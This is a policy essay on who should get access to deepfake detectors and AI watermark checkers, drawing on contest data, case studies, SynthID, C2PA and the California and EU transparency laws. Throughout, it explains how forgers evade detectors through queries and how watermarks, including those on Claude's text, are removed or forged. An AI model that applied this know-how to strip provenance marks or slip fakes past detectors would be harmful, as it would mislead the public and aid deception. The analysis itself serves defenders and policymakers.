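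They started from the detection dilemma, the claim that a detector becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible, and concluded that no single way of handling it is best. They also doubted that governments could impose a particular approach, since governments had struggled to limit the spread of strong encryption software. Instead of restricting access, some laws now require companies to offer public detection tools.

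### Five levels of exposure

Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure, listed here from the most open to the most closed.

| Level | What outsiders get | What Leibowicz and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | The whole program, with its parameters | Any determined forger can hide the cues it relies on |
| Open queries | Verdicts on almost any number of items | A determined forger will eventually get a fake through |
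| Published method | A full description, without the parameters | Only people with data, computing power and research skill can rebuild it |
| Controlled access | A limited number of verdicts, for approved users | Trusted groups can share results without losing much |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that it exists | It still does badly on kinds of fake it was not trained on |

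They illustrate the levels with invented characters. Nancy leads technical work for a military intelligence agency and can hire or coerce almost anyone. When a researcher publishes a detector's method, Nancy and Facebook each train a secret version on far more data than the researcher had. The two versions have slightly different weaknesses, so Facebook may catch a few fakes that Nancy's version passes, but her fakes are much more likely to get through than before. When Google shares a detector with selected newsrooms, Nancy uses a password stolen from a New York Times reporter to test her next campaign against it. Google notices the burst of traffic and locks the account. Paul, who makes fakes for profit with consumer apps, never hears of the detector, so he doesn't understand why the newspaper keeps exposing him.

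These stories make the argument easy to follow, but they don't test it. The order of the levels is also open to doubt. Carlini and Farid fooled a detector they could not query by training a cruder one on similar pictures. If a detector's training data are public, a published method may help a forger more than a query service would, especially if fooling the service with one short clip takes several hundred thousand queries.

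Stray and colleagues later distinguished more forms of controlled access. An operator can run a detector as a secured service for vetted users and suspend any account that sends a suspicious volume or pattern of queries. People without an account can use "detection on demand", forwarding a doubtful item to an allied group that has an account. A small newspaper, for example, can have an item checked without holding a password that someone could steal.

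### What a defender gives away by acting

A forger who cannot query a detector can still learn from what its owner does. Leibowicz and colleagues rank these signals by how much they reveal. A platform reveals the most when it acts on a post immediately, for example by removing it, labelling it or showing it to fewer people. Delayed action reveals less because the forger has to wait. News organisations that expose a fake, and prosecutors who use one as evidence, also reveal that it was recognised. A platform reveals much less if it later acts against an account without naming the post, and nothing if it only counts fakes for its own statistics.

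Delaying a detector's verdicts most hinders a forger who learns from each attempt before making the next. If every verdict arrives a day late, 1,000 attempts in sequence take almost three years. The delay barely hinders someone who posts 1,000 versions from 1,000 accounts in one afternoon and checks the next day which are still up.

Delay also gives the fake time to spread, and the paper's hypothetical teenage bully is satisfied if his video stays up for a few hours. Vague penalties hurt honest users too. If most of a detector's alerts are wrong, a platform that quietly restricts accounts without naming the post will mostly restrict people who posted genuine videos, and they won't know what to appeal. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that withholding the reasons for a verdict may make people trust it less.

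They recommend "goldilocks exposure", neither too open nor too closed. If owners share too little, fewer researchers work on detection and most defenders miss the latest advances. According to Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, an expert at its 2020 workshops estimated that researchers were already publishing about twice as many papers on making deepfakes as on detecting them. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, complained to Fortune (2020) about the same imbalance.

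Leibowicz and colleagues also advise defenders to use their best detectors sparingly, because each use makes a detector less likely to work later, particularly against the most capable opponents. They would reserve the strongest detectors for media that could affect millions of lives and for internal statistics. Civil society organisations would give people they had vetted accounts for weaker detectors, with a limit on queries, and would lose their own access if they vetted carelessly. Suspicious items that could do enough harm would go to stronger detectors.

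The advice seems right about heavy use but seems to overstate the harm of each single use. A forger learns very little from one verdict on one video, and the damage comes from thousands of verdicts that he can connect to his own changes. Rare use also has a drawback, because if the owner uses a detector only in a national crisis, few people will have had a chance to find its mistakes beforehand.

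### How far a query limit helps

Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that a forger needs 1,000 tries on average to get past a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy, which is part of the case for limiting queries. If the tries are independent, a forger limited to 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of success.

Accuracy also counts verdicts on genuine items, so a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate does not necessarily miss one fake in 1,000. If 1 video in 10,000 is fake, a program that labels every video genuine is 99.99 per cent accurate but misses every fake. The estimate holds only if the detector catches 99.9 per cent of fakes. Hive's commercial detector caught 85 per cent of manipulated faces at its strict threshold. The next table shows the chance of getting at least one fake through, still assuming independent tries.

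| Tries | Detector misses 1 fake in 1,000 | Misses 1 in 100 | Misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 600 (20 a day for 30 days) | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

A limit of 20 queries therefore protects an excellent detector and does almost nothing for a mediocre one.

The tries are not independent in practice, since variations of one fake usually share the cue that gave it away. Suppose that no small variation passes for nine fakes in ten, and that one variation in 100 passes for the rest. The average is still one in 1,000, and the chance of success within 20 tries is still about 2 per cent. But the chance within 1,000 tries is only 10 per cent, because most forgers are working from a fake whose variations never pass. A forger could get closer to independent tries by making a new fake each time, which is more work.

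A forger who can see a detector's numerical score can use it to guide his changes to a fake. Suppose the fake scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.50, and each small change is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.01. If he keeps only the changes that lower it, and their effects add up, he needs 40 of them and will find them in about 80 queries. Real detectors can be harder to fool. The score-guided attack by Hussain and colleagues took an average of 2,153 queries per video frame, more than the supposed average of 1,000, though it worked on fakes that random changes might never have got through. Showing only a label slows this kind of search but doesn't prevent it, since Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers found their good words from a filter's verdicts alone.

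The Partnership on AI suggested limiting requests to a "reasonable human level" to stop anyone from automatically training a generator against the detector, even with a stolen account. It considered unauthorised access almost certain for any tool used worldwide. One of its experts thought a day of unlimited access would be enough to build a generator that beat the detector. At 20 queries a day, the attack by Hussain and colleagues would take about 88 years for a ten-second clip.

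That figure is for one account. If anyone can sign up, a forger can open thousands, so a query limit works only if somebody checks who the users are. The limit also does nothing against a forger who practises on a different detector or asks an image tool to make his picture more realistic, because he never queries the restricted detector.

### What secrecy cannot fix

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge showed how weak detectors can be before anyone attacks them. The winning entry, by Selim Seferbekov, correctly classified about 65 per cent of the clips that Facebook had hidden from entrants. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that none of the 2,114 participants reached 70 per cent.

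*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), written by the team that built the test at Facebook, reports that half of the 10,000 hidden clips were fakes. Half of the clips came from the internet, and half were footage of paid actors that Facebook had commissioned. The 65 per cent is therefore an average over familiar and unfamiliar material. Leibowicz and colleagues instead describe the hidden clips as data from the platform's users.

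On the internet clips alone, the best entries had an AUC of 0.734. The contest ranked entries by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and an entry that gives every clip a 50 per cent chance of being fake scores 0.69. Seferbekov's entry scored 0.20 on the clips of actors and 0.66 on the internet clips, so on real-world material its probabilities were hardly more useful than a constant 50 per cent.

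Nobody had designed a fake to evade these particular detectors. Facebook did alter about 79 per cent of its own clips with noise, blur, lower resolution, overlaid pictures or filters that gave people a dog's nose, partly to imitate what a forger might try. But these changes were random, and a forger with access to the detectors could do much better. Detectors in a 2024 contest scored higher but had a related weakness. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Inclusion 2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge*, the leading teams had high AUCs but still had poor detection rates when they kept false alarms low.

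That weakness matters most on a large platform, where fakes are rare. The share of alerts that are correct is

correct alerts = (d × f) / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

where d is the detection rate, a the false alarm rate and f the share of videos that are fake. If 1 video in 10,000 is fake, even a detector with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is right in only about 1 per cent of its alerts. For half to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fakes might be rarer than one in a million, in which case about one alert in 10,000 would be right.

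The contest winner was much further from being usable. When Dolhansky and colleagues set it to catch only a tenth of the fakes among the internet clips, 98 per cent of its alerts were correct. If those clips were evenly split between real and fake, it wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the real ones. At that rate, on a platform where 1 video in 10,000 is fake, about one alert in 200 would be right. To catch 90 per cent of the fakes, it would have had to flag roughly three-quarters of the genuine clips.

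Keeping a detector secret doesn't change these figures, but testing only doubtful items does. Journalists and investigators, who tend to test doubtful items, are therefore better placed to use a detector than the platforms that own the best ones.

### Who needs access

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has argued since the early days of deepfakes that detection must reach people outside the large companies. It cites a video from Myanmar after the 2021 military coup, in which a detained politician accused the country's ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, of taking cash and gold. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Some ran the clip through an online detector, which rated it a fake with more than 90 per cent certainty.

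WITNESS thinks the video was probably not a deepfake. The people who tested it didn't know how such tools work or when they fail, and they had no expert to ask. A score of 90 per cent means that a clip resembled the fakes in the detector's training data, not that it has a 90 per cent chance of being fake. Even a genuine recording would not show that a prisoner had spoken freely. Cases like this also help anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

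In 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI asked focus groups about the detection dilemma. The participants were journalists, fact-checkers and activists who had attended earlier meetings on Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, such as the International Fact-Checking Network or Abraji, Brazil's association of investigative journalists. But they warned against assuming that a country's dominant news organisations are trusted there or independent of its government. They also wanted some open tools, particularly for community groups that no intermediary would serve.

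WITNESS concluded that access must be both controlled and open, and that forensic experts should be on call for the hardest cases. The Myanmar video is much better evidence for having experts on call than for open tools, because an open tool misled people. WITNESS warns that open tools without training or context are "more dangerous than useful".

Leibowicz and colleagues also warn that restrictions might keep detectors working in rich countries while leaving people in poorer ones without any. They argue for spending money on vetting organisations and on forensic services in the poorer countries, though some people would accept unequal access if the alternative were detectors that fail everywhere.

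### When publishing research helps attackers more

Access to a tool is separate from publication of the research behind it, though the two often come together. When OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that these arguments carry over to AI.

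They extended work by Swire and others into a list of factors to compare. For attackers, these include whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge, such as a detector's design, into an attack. For defenders, they include whether a good remedy exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Programmers can usually fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, but the weaknesses that AI exploits are often ordinary habits. Criminals once deceived a company over the telephone with a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Detecting such calls might mean monitoring everyone's conversations, at considerable expense, and flagging some innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing harms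 security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe cite an experiment with Grover, a language model that writes news articles, as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Grover's makers used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised as machine-written, and the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

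Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the research but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new idea mostly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and trained parameters help those who can't afford to do the training.

On this reasoning, a published detection method does little for a newsroom, which can't build a detector from a paper. A query service for vetted journalists would help them a lot without helping forgers much. Large platforms may not need either, because they employ researchers who could work out the method. A state agency might rebuild or steal a restricted detector. Restrictions would mainly hold back moderately skilled forgers, who probably far outnumber those with a state's resources.

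Image tools may have shrunk that group since then. Kim and colleagues got manipulated faces past almost every deepfake detector they tried by giving an image tool a one-sentence request in ordinary language, so even an unskilled forger may no longer need the research. If so, secrecy protects less than Shevlane and Dafoe would have expected in 2020, at least against that kind of attack.

The two researchers also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead which rule the whole field should follow. Their framework deliberately leaves out the general benefits of open science, but one of those benefits directly affects the security of detectors. Because other people had published how pulse detectors worked, Harraq could show that the detectors were mostly measuring flicker.

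### Publishing the method first and the code later

For the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Partnership on AI committee proposed publishing the winning teams' methods at once but holding back their code and trained models for perhaps six months to a year. Trusted organisations would immediately get a licence to use the detectors. This would give defenders a head start before everything became public.

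Entrants to Facebook's contest did not have to share their models, according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*. But Seferbekov had to make his algorithm public to collect the top prize of $500,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. Facebook kept the detector on its own platform secret to prevent reverse engineering, and expected its engineers to borrow ideas from the winner. Before the release, teams from Oxford, Singapore and Munich tried to trick the winning detectors so that researchers would know their weaknesses.

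Dolhansky and colleagues' 2020 paper lists public code repositories for at least four of the five winning teams, so it seems nobody held the code back for a full year. A delay would have slowed less skilled people who needed the finished code, but it would not have stopped Neekhara and colleagues, whose 2020 attack on the winning detectors involved Facebook researchers.

One weakness of delaying a detector's public release is that detectors go out of date quickly. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020 later did no better than guessing on pictures from newer generators. A journalist who waits a year may receive a tool that no longer works on current fakes, while a forger can still practise on the old code if newer detectors share its design. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the organisations that get early licences, and the choice of those organisations matters more than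 the length of the delay.

Researchers at a university took a similar position in Route Fifty's *In a Battle of AI Versus AI* (2020). They thought that everyone should ideally have a detector, but that developers should first improve the detectors and protect them from hackers. They did not want a long delay, because anyone could already get the tools to make deepfakes.

### Open and closed detectors in 2025 and 2026

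In 2021 Stray and colleagues found that most detectors were private tools that large companies used on their own platforms, open-source programs from researchers, or commercial products available to almost any customer. All three kinds still exist. Hive, for example, sells its detectors' verdicts, and Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests show how much an outsider can learn from such a service.

The best-known open service is the DeepFake-o-meter, which Siwei Lyu's laboratory runs at the University at Buffalo. In an early interview reposted by REDEF, Lyu declined to describe a new way of detecting deepfakes because "we have a little advantage over the forgers right now". He later changed his approach, after years of requests from journalists, police officers and social media users who needed quick answers and had to go through an expert like him.

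*DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version as an open-source platform that brings together leading detection methods. Anyone can open a free account, upload a file and usually have results in under a minute (University at Buffalo, 2024). The service runs several detectors from different research groups and shows each result. In University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), Lyu argues that closed tools may be accurate but give a single answer, which could be biased, without disclosing their algorithms. Users can also let the laboratory train detectors on their uploads, so open access gives the laboratory examples of the fakes that people actually encounter.

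The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* received more than 6,300 submissions between November 2023 and September 2024, or about 20 a day. A forger who submitted thousands of variations would have stood out, but he had no need to, because he could run the public source code on his own computer. The service's page was still inviting users in January 2026. It describes the detectors as research prototypes and advises people to treat the results with caution, which is fair, since a journalist may learn nothing from several detectors that disagree.

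Biometric Update's *Deepfake competition results announced emphasizing ethical technology use* reports that VisionRush, a team in the 2024 contest, also released its detector publicly to make it easier for others to deploy one. The news reached the top of the trending list on Weibo, the Chinese social network.

Most people have no detector or expert to consult, so they may ask a chatbot whether something is fake. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

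In Britain, public bodies have begun to build or commission their own tools. ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge showcase* (2024) describes a government-run challenge at which teams demonstrated detectors. In September 2026, McConvey's *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* reported plans for a National Centre for Information Defence to counter hostile states.

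The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, tried out a system for flagging deepfakes during the local elections of May 2026. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the results in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). The system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff read those and judged ten to be seriously misleading, which the commission referred to social media companies or the police.

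About 7 per cent of the alerts were therefore useful, which is good for such a rare target. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would have flagged some 30,000 posts, far too many for a small staff to read. The commission's false alarm rate was at most 137 in three million, or about 1 in 22,000. Rangarajan did not say how many misleading posts the system missed, and such a strict threshold may have missed many. Misleading posts are also not necessarily synthetic, so the figures measure more than the ability to recognise deepfakes.

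Rangarajan wants to warn candidates within three hours, the time he thinks a fake needs to go viral. He gave the example of a fake video in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win Ireland's 2025 presidential election, appeared to withdraw and announce that the vote was off. A candidate who receives such a warning will probably denounce the video at once, so a forger who tests the system by posting fakes may quickly learn which ones it catches. But the forger would get only a few answers, and only about fakes that staff considered serious.

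On 1 December, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the British government had refused to ban such videos because there was no reliable way to tell what is real. A ban would require a reliable judgment on every disputed video, while the commission's system only has to find a small number of posts worth a person's time.

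## Watermarks and laws that require public detection tools

The detectors described so far look for differences that a forger or a generator left by accident. A company that runs a generator can also add a difference on purpose, by putting a hidden signal, called a watermark, into everything the program produces and checking for it later. The watermark does not fade as the pictures become more realistic. But anyone who wants to pass off a marked picture as a photograph has a reason to remove the mark, and watermarks can't help identify pictures from generators whose makers don't add them.

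For years, each company decided who could use its watermark detector. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required large providers to offer the public a free tool that recognises their own output.

### A cue that only the key reveals

The simplest kind of image watermark starts from a secret key, a random number that decides for each pixel whether to make it slightly lighter or slightly darker. The detector has the same key and calculates

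c = average of (xᵢ × wᵢ) over all pixels

where xᵢ is how far pixel i lies above or below the picture's average brightness, and wᵢ is +1 if the key makes that pixel lighter and −1 if it makes it darker. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the brightness of a 250,000-pixel picture typically varies by 50 levels, c will be 0, give or take 50/√250,000, or 0.1. Moving every pixel by one level in the direction set by the key raises c to about 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would wrongly flag about three unmarked pictures in ten million.

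That false alarm rate follows from the randomness of the key, so it is the same whatever the pictures show. Nobody can calculate a learned detector's false alarm rate in advance. The company can also publish the method, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule, because the changes look like faint noise to anyone without the key.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system. One neural network adds the mark to a finished picture and another detects it. A version for partner companies also hides a 136-bit message, which can help to record where the picture came from.

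A text watermark works through the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), SynthID-Text influences a language model's choice among equally likely options in a way that acts as a key. Suppose the key marks one word in each pair of equally good ones, such as "big" and "large", and the model picks the marked word three times in four. Over 100 such choices, a human writer will pick the marked word about 50 times, give or take 5, and the model about 75 times. Short texts are hard to judge because, over 16 choices, the model will pick about 12 marked words, and one human writer in 26 would pick at least that many by chance.

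Each preferred word is ordinary, so a reader without the key notices nothing. In the terms of Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, the watermark widens the distance between human and machine text only for someone who has the key.

### What a public checker gives away

The same key places and detects this kind of watermark. In the pixel example, anyone who has the key can reverse each change to remove the mark, or add the mark to their own picture. The company therefore cannot hand out the detector, but it can run the detector itself on files that people send in.

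In 1998 the watermarking researchers Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz warned that a detector's verdicts alone can be enough to defeat a watermark. An attacker damages a marked picture until the detector only just recognises the mark. A tiny change against the key's pattern can then flip the verdict, so the attacker learns something about the pattern from each answer. In their example, this would take roughly one query per pixel, or 250,000 queries. The attacker could then remove the mark from the undamaged picture with changes of a single brightness level.

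If every picture carries the same pattern, an attacker has to find it only once. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows how a much more careful scheme can have this weakness. The scheme marks the starting noise of a diffusion model, here a list of 16,384 or 65,536 numbers. The key determines whether each number is positive or negative, and the detector estimates these signs by working backward from the finished picture.

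Without the key, the signs of the numbers look random, but an attacker who knows the method can estimate the numbers and flip their signs by pushing them across zero. Other researchers had therefore scrambled the numbers with a secret rotation, so that the attacker could not tell which way to push. They proved that an attacker who cannot query the detector then does no better than someone adding random noise. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can query the detector can recover the rotation, which leaves every picture made with it vulnerable.

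Lee and Chang propose a scheme that uses a fresh rotation for every picture and hides that rotation under a permanent secret one. They consider an attacker who prepares all his queries in advance, and who can therefore get round a query limit by spreading them over many accounts and days. They proved that no efficient attacker of this kind does noticeably better than somebody adding random noise about 1.4 times as strong. The proof does not cover an attacker who adapts each query to the last answer. It also doesn't guarantee that a mark will survive, since strong enough noise removes any watermark.

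A forger may need far fewer queries than this. If his method for removing the mark doesn't use a detector, he can check whether it worked with a single query to a public detector, and no practical daily limit would prevent that.

### Marks on genuine pictures

An attacker can also put a watermark on a genuine photograph so that it passes for AI-generated. CASA's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* describes how Andreas Müller and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum did this by altering a real image until its underlying representation resembled that of a watermarked image. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that Müller's method needed only one watermarked image to produce forgeries that detectors accepted with high confidence (AUC close to 1). These attacks targeted academic schemes that set the generator's starting noise,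 not SynthID.

Forged marks increase the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a genuine video could add a watermark to a copy and use an official checker's result to claim that the video is fake. He might not even need to forge a mark, because SynthID marks edited pictures as well as generated ones. A photograph of a real scene can therefore carry an authentic mark if somebody used an AI editor to make a small correction.

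Gowal and colleagues make copying harder by training their system to tie each mark to the content of its picture. They also explored adding a second check, so that a picture counts as Google's only if it carries the right mark and resembles something in a database of what Google's generators have produced. An unrelated photograph with a copied mark would fail the second check. But the database is expensive to keep, and chance matches become more common as it grows.

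### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature avoids the leak because the key that checks it is different from the key that makes it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records attached to a file. A camera, editing program or generator records where the file came from, calculates a short number from the file's exact contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The public key doesn't help anyone make a new signature, so people can copy the checker, take it apart and query it as often as they like. DKIM signatures on email use the same principle.

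The record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip such data by accident. Most genuine photographs have no record either, so a missing one is almost no evidence that an image is fake. A valid signature also shows only who vouched for a file. Someone who steals a private key can sign any file until others stop trusting that key.

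A signature is valid only for one exact file, so an attacker has no borderline cases to explore. However, saving the picture again at a lower quality breaks the signature. A watermark has to remain recognisable after compression, cropping and resizing, so its detector must accept an enormous number of slightly different pictures. An attacker can therefore search for small changes that flip the detector's verdict. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to use both signatures and watermarks.

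### How Google opened SynthID

Google announced its watermarking system, SynthID, in August 2023 and at first shared the detector with only a few others. On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a website for checking for the watermark, and Google gave access to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. When Gowal and colleagues published their paper that October, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, but only trusted testers could verify them. On 20 November, Google let everyone check images in its Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). It added video checks in December.

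In early October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site sets daily limits, bans automated bulk checking and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. The fingerprints might help Google notice somebody who submits many versions of one picture. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that Apple will join soon. Google warns on the site that it is not a general AI detector. A verdict of "not detected" may mean that a person made the picture, that a generator made it without a watermark, or that heavy editing removed the mark.

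Google's SynthID watermark works well when nobody tries to remove it. In the summer of 2026, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms while he was absent from public view. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark was still there after people shared screenshots of the image. A signed record would have been lost at the first screenshot. In Google's own tests, Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations at their most severe settings. The partner version recognised 99.7 per cent of marked images at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, while the best of the other methods managed 83 per cent.

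Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, tested nine methods of deliberately removing a watermark, including two of their own, on 20 images from a Google generator. They used the Gemini app to check whether the mark was still there. Eight of the nine methods defeated the check on all 20 images, and one failed on all 20. None of the eight used the detector to guide the removal. The sample is small, but a method would be unlikely to succeed on all 20 images if its true success rate were below about 86 per cent. The successful methods varied considerably in how much they degraded the images. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* gives a lower figure for UnMarker, one of the eight, which worked more than half the time across several systems, including SynthID. Kassis, one of UnMarker's developers, complained that people were promoting watermarking as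 a "perfect solution".

There is less agreement about a tool that a developer known as Aloshdenny released in the spring of 2026. He claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern well enough to strip marks from pictures or add them to others. Weatherbed (2026), in the Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, quotes Google's reply that the tool cannot systematically remove the marks. The developer conceded that he had confused the detector without deleting the signal. Lee and Chang nevertheless count the tool as a usable approximation of the detector. If they are right, a forger can practise on it privately, without Google's query limits.

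Removal can leave its own trace, as it did in photo forensics. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a detector on the output of six removal methods, and the detector told cleaned pictures from untouched ones about 98 per cent of the time. This is a useful second line of defence, but it again relies on an accidental cue, which the next removal method may not leave.

Photo analysts can re-examine an old forgery with a better test, but Google cannot change the watermarks in pictures already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues can update their detector at any time, but it must still recognise pictures that an earlier version marked, so a weakness in that version lasts as long as those pictures do.

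### OpenAI's caution

OpenAI was more reluctant at first. In May 2024 it invited only research laboratories and non-profit journalism groups to apply for access to a detector for pictures from its generator DALL·E 3. The company said the detector recognised about 98 per cent of those pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary ones.

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. The company thought it was 99.9 per cent effective when there was enough text, but nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Staff also disagreed about who should have the detector, which would be of little use if too few people had it but might let somebody work out the method if too many did. OpenAI then said publicly that the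 watermark withstood light paraphrasing but was easy to defeat by rewording the text with another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Commercial concerns and the dilemma over sharing the detector were both reasons to withhold the watermark, so it is hard to tell how much the dilemma influenced the decision.

For images, OpenAI joined SynthID in May 2026. It also released its own public checking tool that year, according to an overview by the EBU, the union of Europe's public broadcasters. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) looked for SynthID marks in 200 pictures from an OpenAI generator that people had posted on X. Only 36 had one, and the earliest dated from 25 April. Many pictures made just before the change are still online, and the checker can't show that they are real by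 finding no mark.

### California requires a public tool

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly available in the state. It applies to images, video and sound, but not to text. A covered provider must embed a hidden disclosure in its output and offer a free tool that lets users check whether the provider's own system created or altered a file.

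The Act was due to apply from 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that AB 853, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, postponed the start to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the requirements are now in force. From January 2027, AB 853 also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file and bars them from knowingly stripping it out, which addresses the main weakness of signed records, that they can be removed.

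The tool must be publicly accessible, except that a provider may place reasonable limits on access to prevent, or respond to, demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generative AI system. The drafters therefore saw that open access carries a security risk, but the exception protects the generator and does not mention the detector or the watermark. A provider could argue that the watermark is part of the system's integrity, since the system adds it, and that a wave of automated queries is a demonstrable risk. An argument based only on possible future attacks looks weaker.

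Two other provisions are in tension. The Act requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. It also requires the tool to have an interface that lets other programs use it without visiting the provider's website. An attacker needs such an interface to send thousands of queries. Google has announced one for SynthID, and Lee and Chang point out that it would make their kind of attack possible. Google's current ban on bulk checking sensibly protects the watermark, but it seems hard to reconcile with the interface requirement unless the exception covers it.

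Supporters emphasized openness. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, which gives the effective date a day early, presents the Act as the start of "a more transparent internet" but says most people won't notice dramatic changes overnight. It quotes supporters including the three chairs of the group that wrote Europe's rules on marking and detection, who said the Act had helped them define and negotiate those rules.

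The strongest objections to California's law come from research on attacks, even where the researchers did not have the law in mind. A mark that eight out of nine methods can remove will not identify a determined forger's work, whether or not the detection tool is public. The same research weakens the case for keeping detection tools secret, because those eight methods worked without one.

### Europe's Article 50

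Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as artificial. It does not specify who must be able to detect them. The Act's preamble left that to codes of practice, which could support arrangements for making detection mechanisms accessible "as appropriate".

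The European Commission published the resulting code on 10 June 2026. Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and companies are free not to sign. Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), still expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The chairs of its marking and detection group describe their rules as aligned with California's. One chair, Christian Riess, is an image forensics researcher, so the group almost certainly knew what attackers do with a public detector, but the chairs' statement on the two laws does not mention it.

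Most of what is known about compliance so far comes from the companies and their lawyers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* says that roughly 190 companies have committed to the European framework. Anthropic watermarks text from all its Claude AI models launched since 2 August and attaches signed records to supported file types. Users cannot turn the watermark off, and the company applies it worldwide, though European law covers only the European market. Models launched earlier have a transition period, and PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* found no date by which Anthropic would finish marking them.

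Anthropic's text watermark has the limits expected of a mark based on the statistics of word choice. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that the mark may be undetectable in short or heavily rewritten text, and may appear in a person's own writing that Claude only proofread or translated. Soon afterwards, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark.

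Anthropic offers its detector only to selected users, including businesses that must check their own Claude output, and asks others to register their interest, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic can restrict access in a way that a large image provider cannot, because California's requirement to provide a public detection tool does not cover text. Somebody who runs Meyer's tool on an essay therefore cannot easily check whether the mark is gone, nor can a teacher who receives the essay easily check whether it ever had one.
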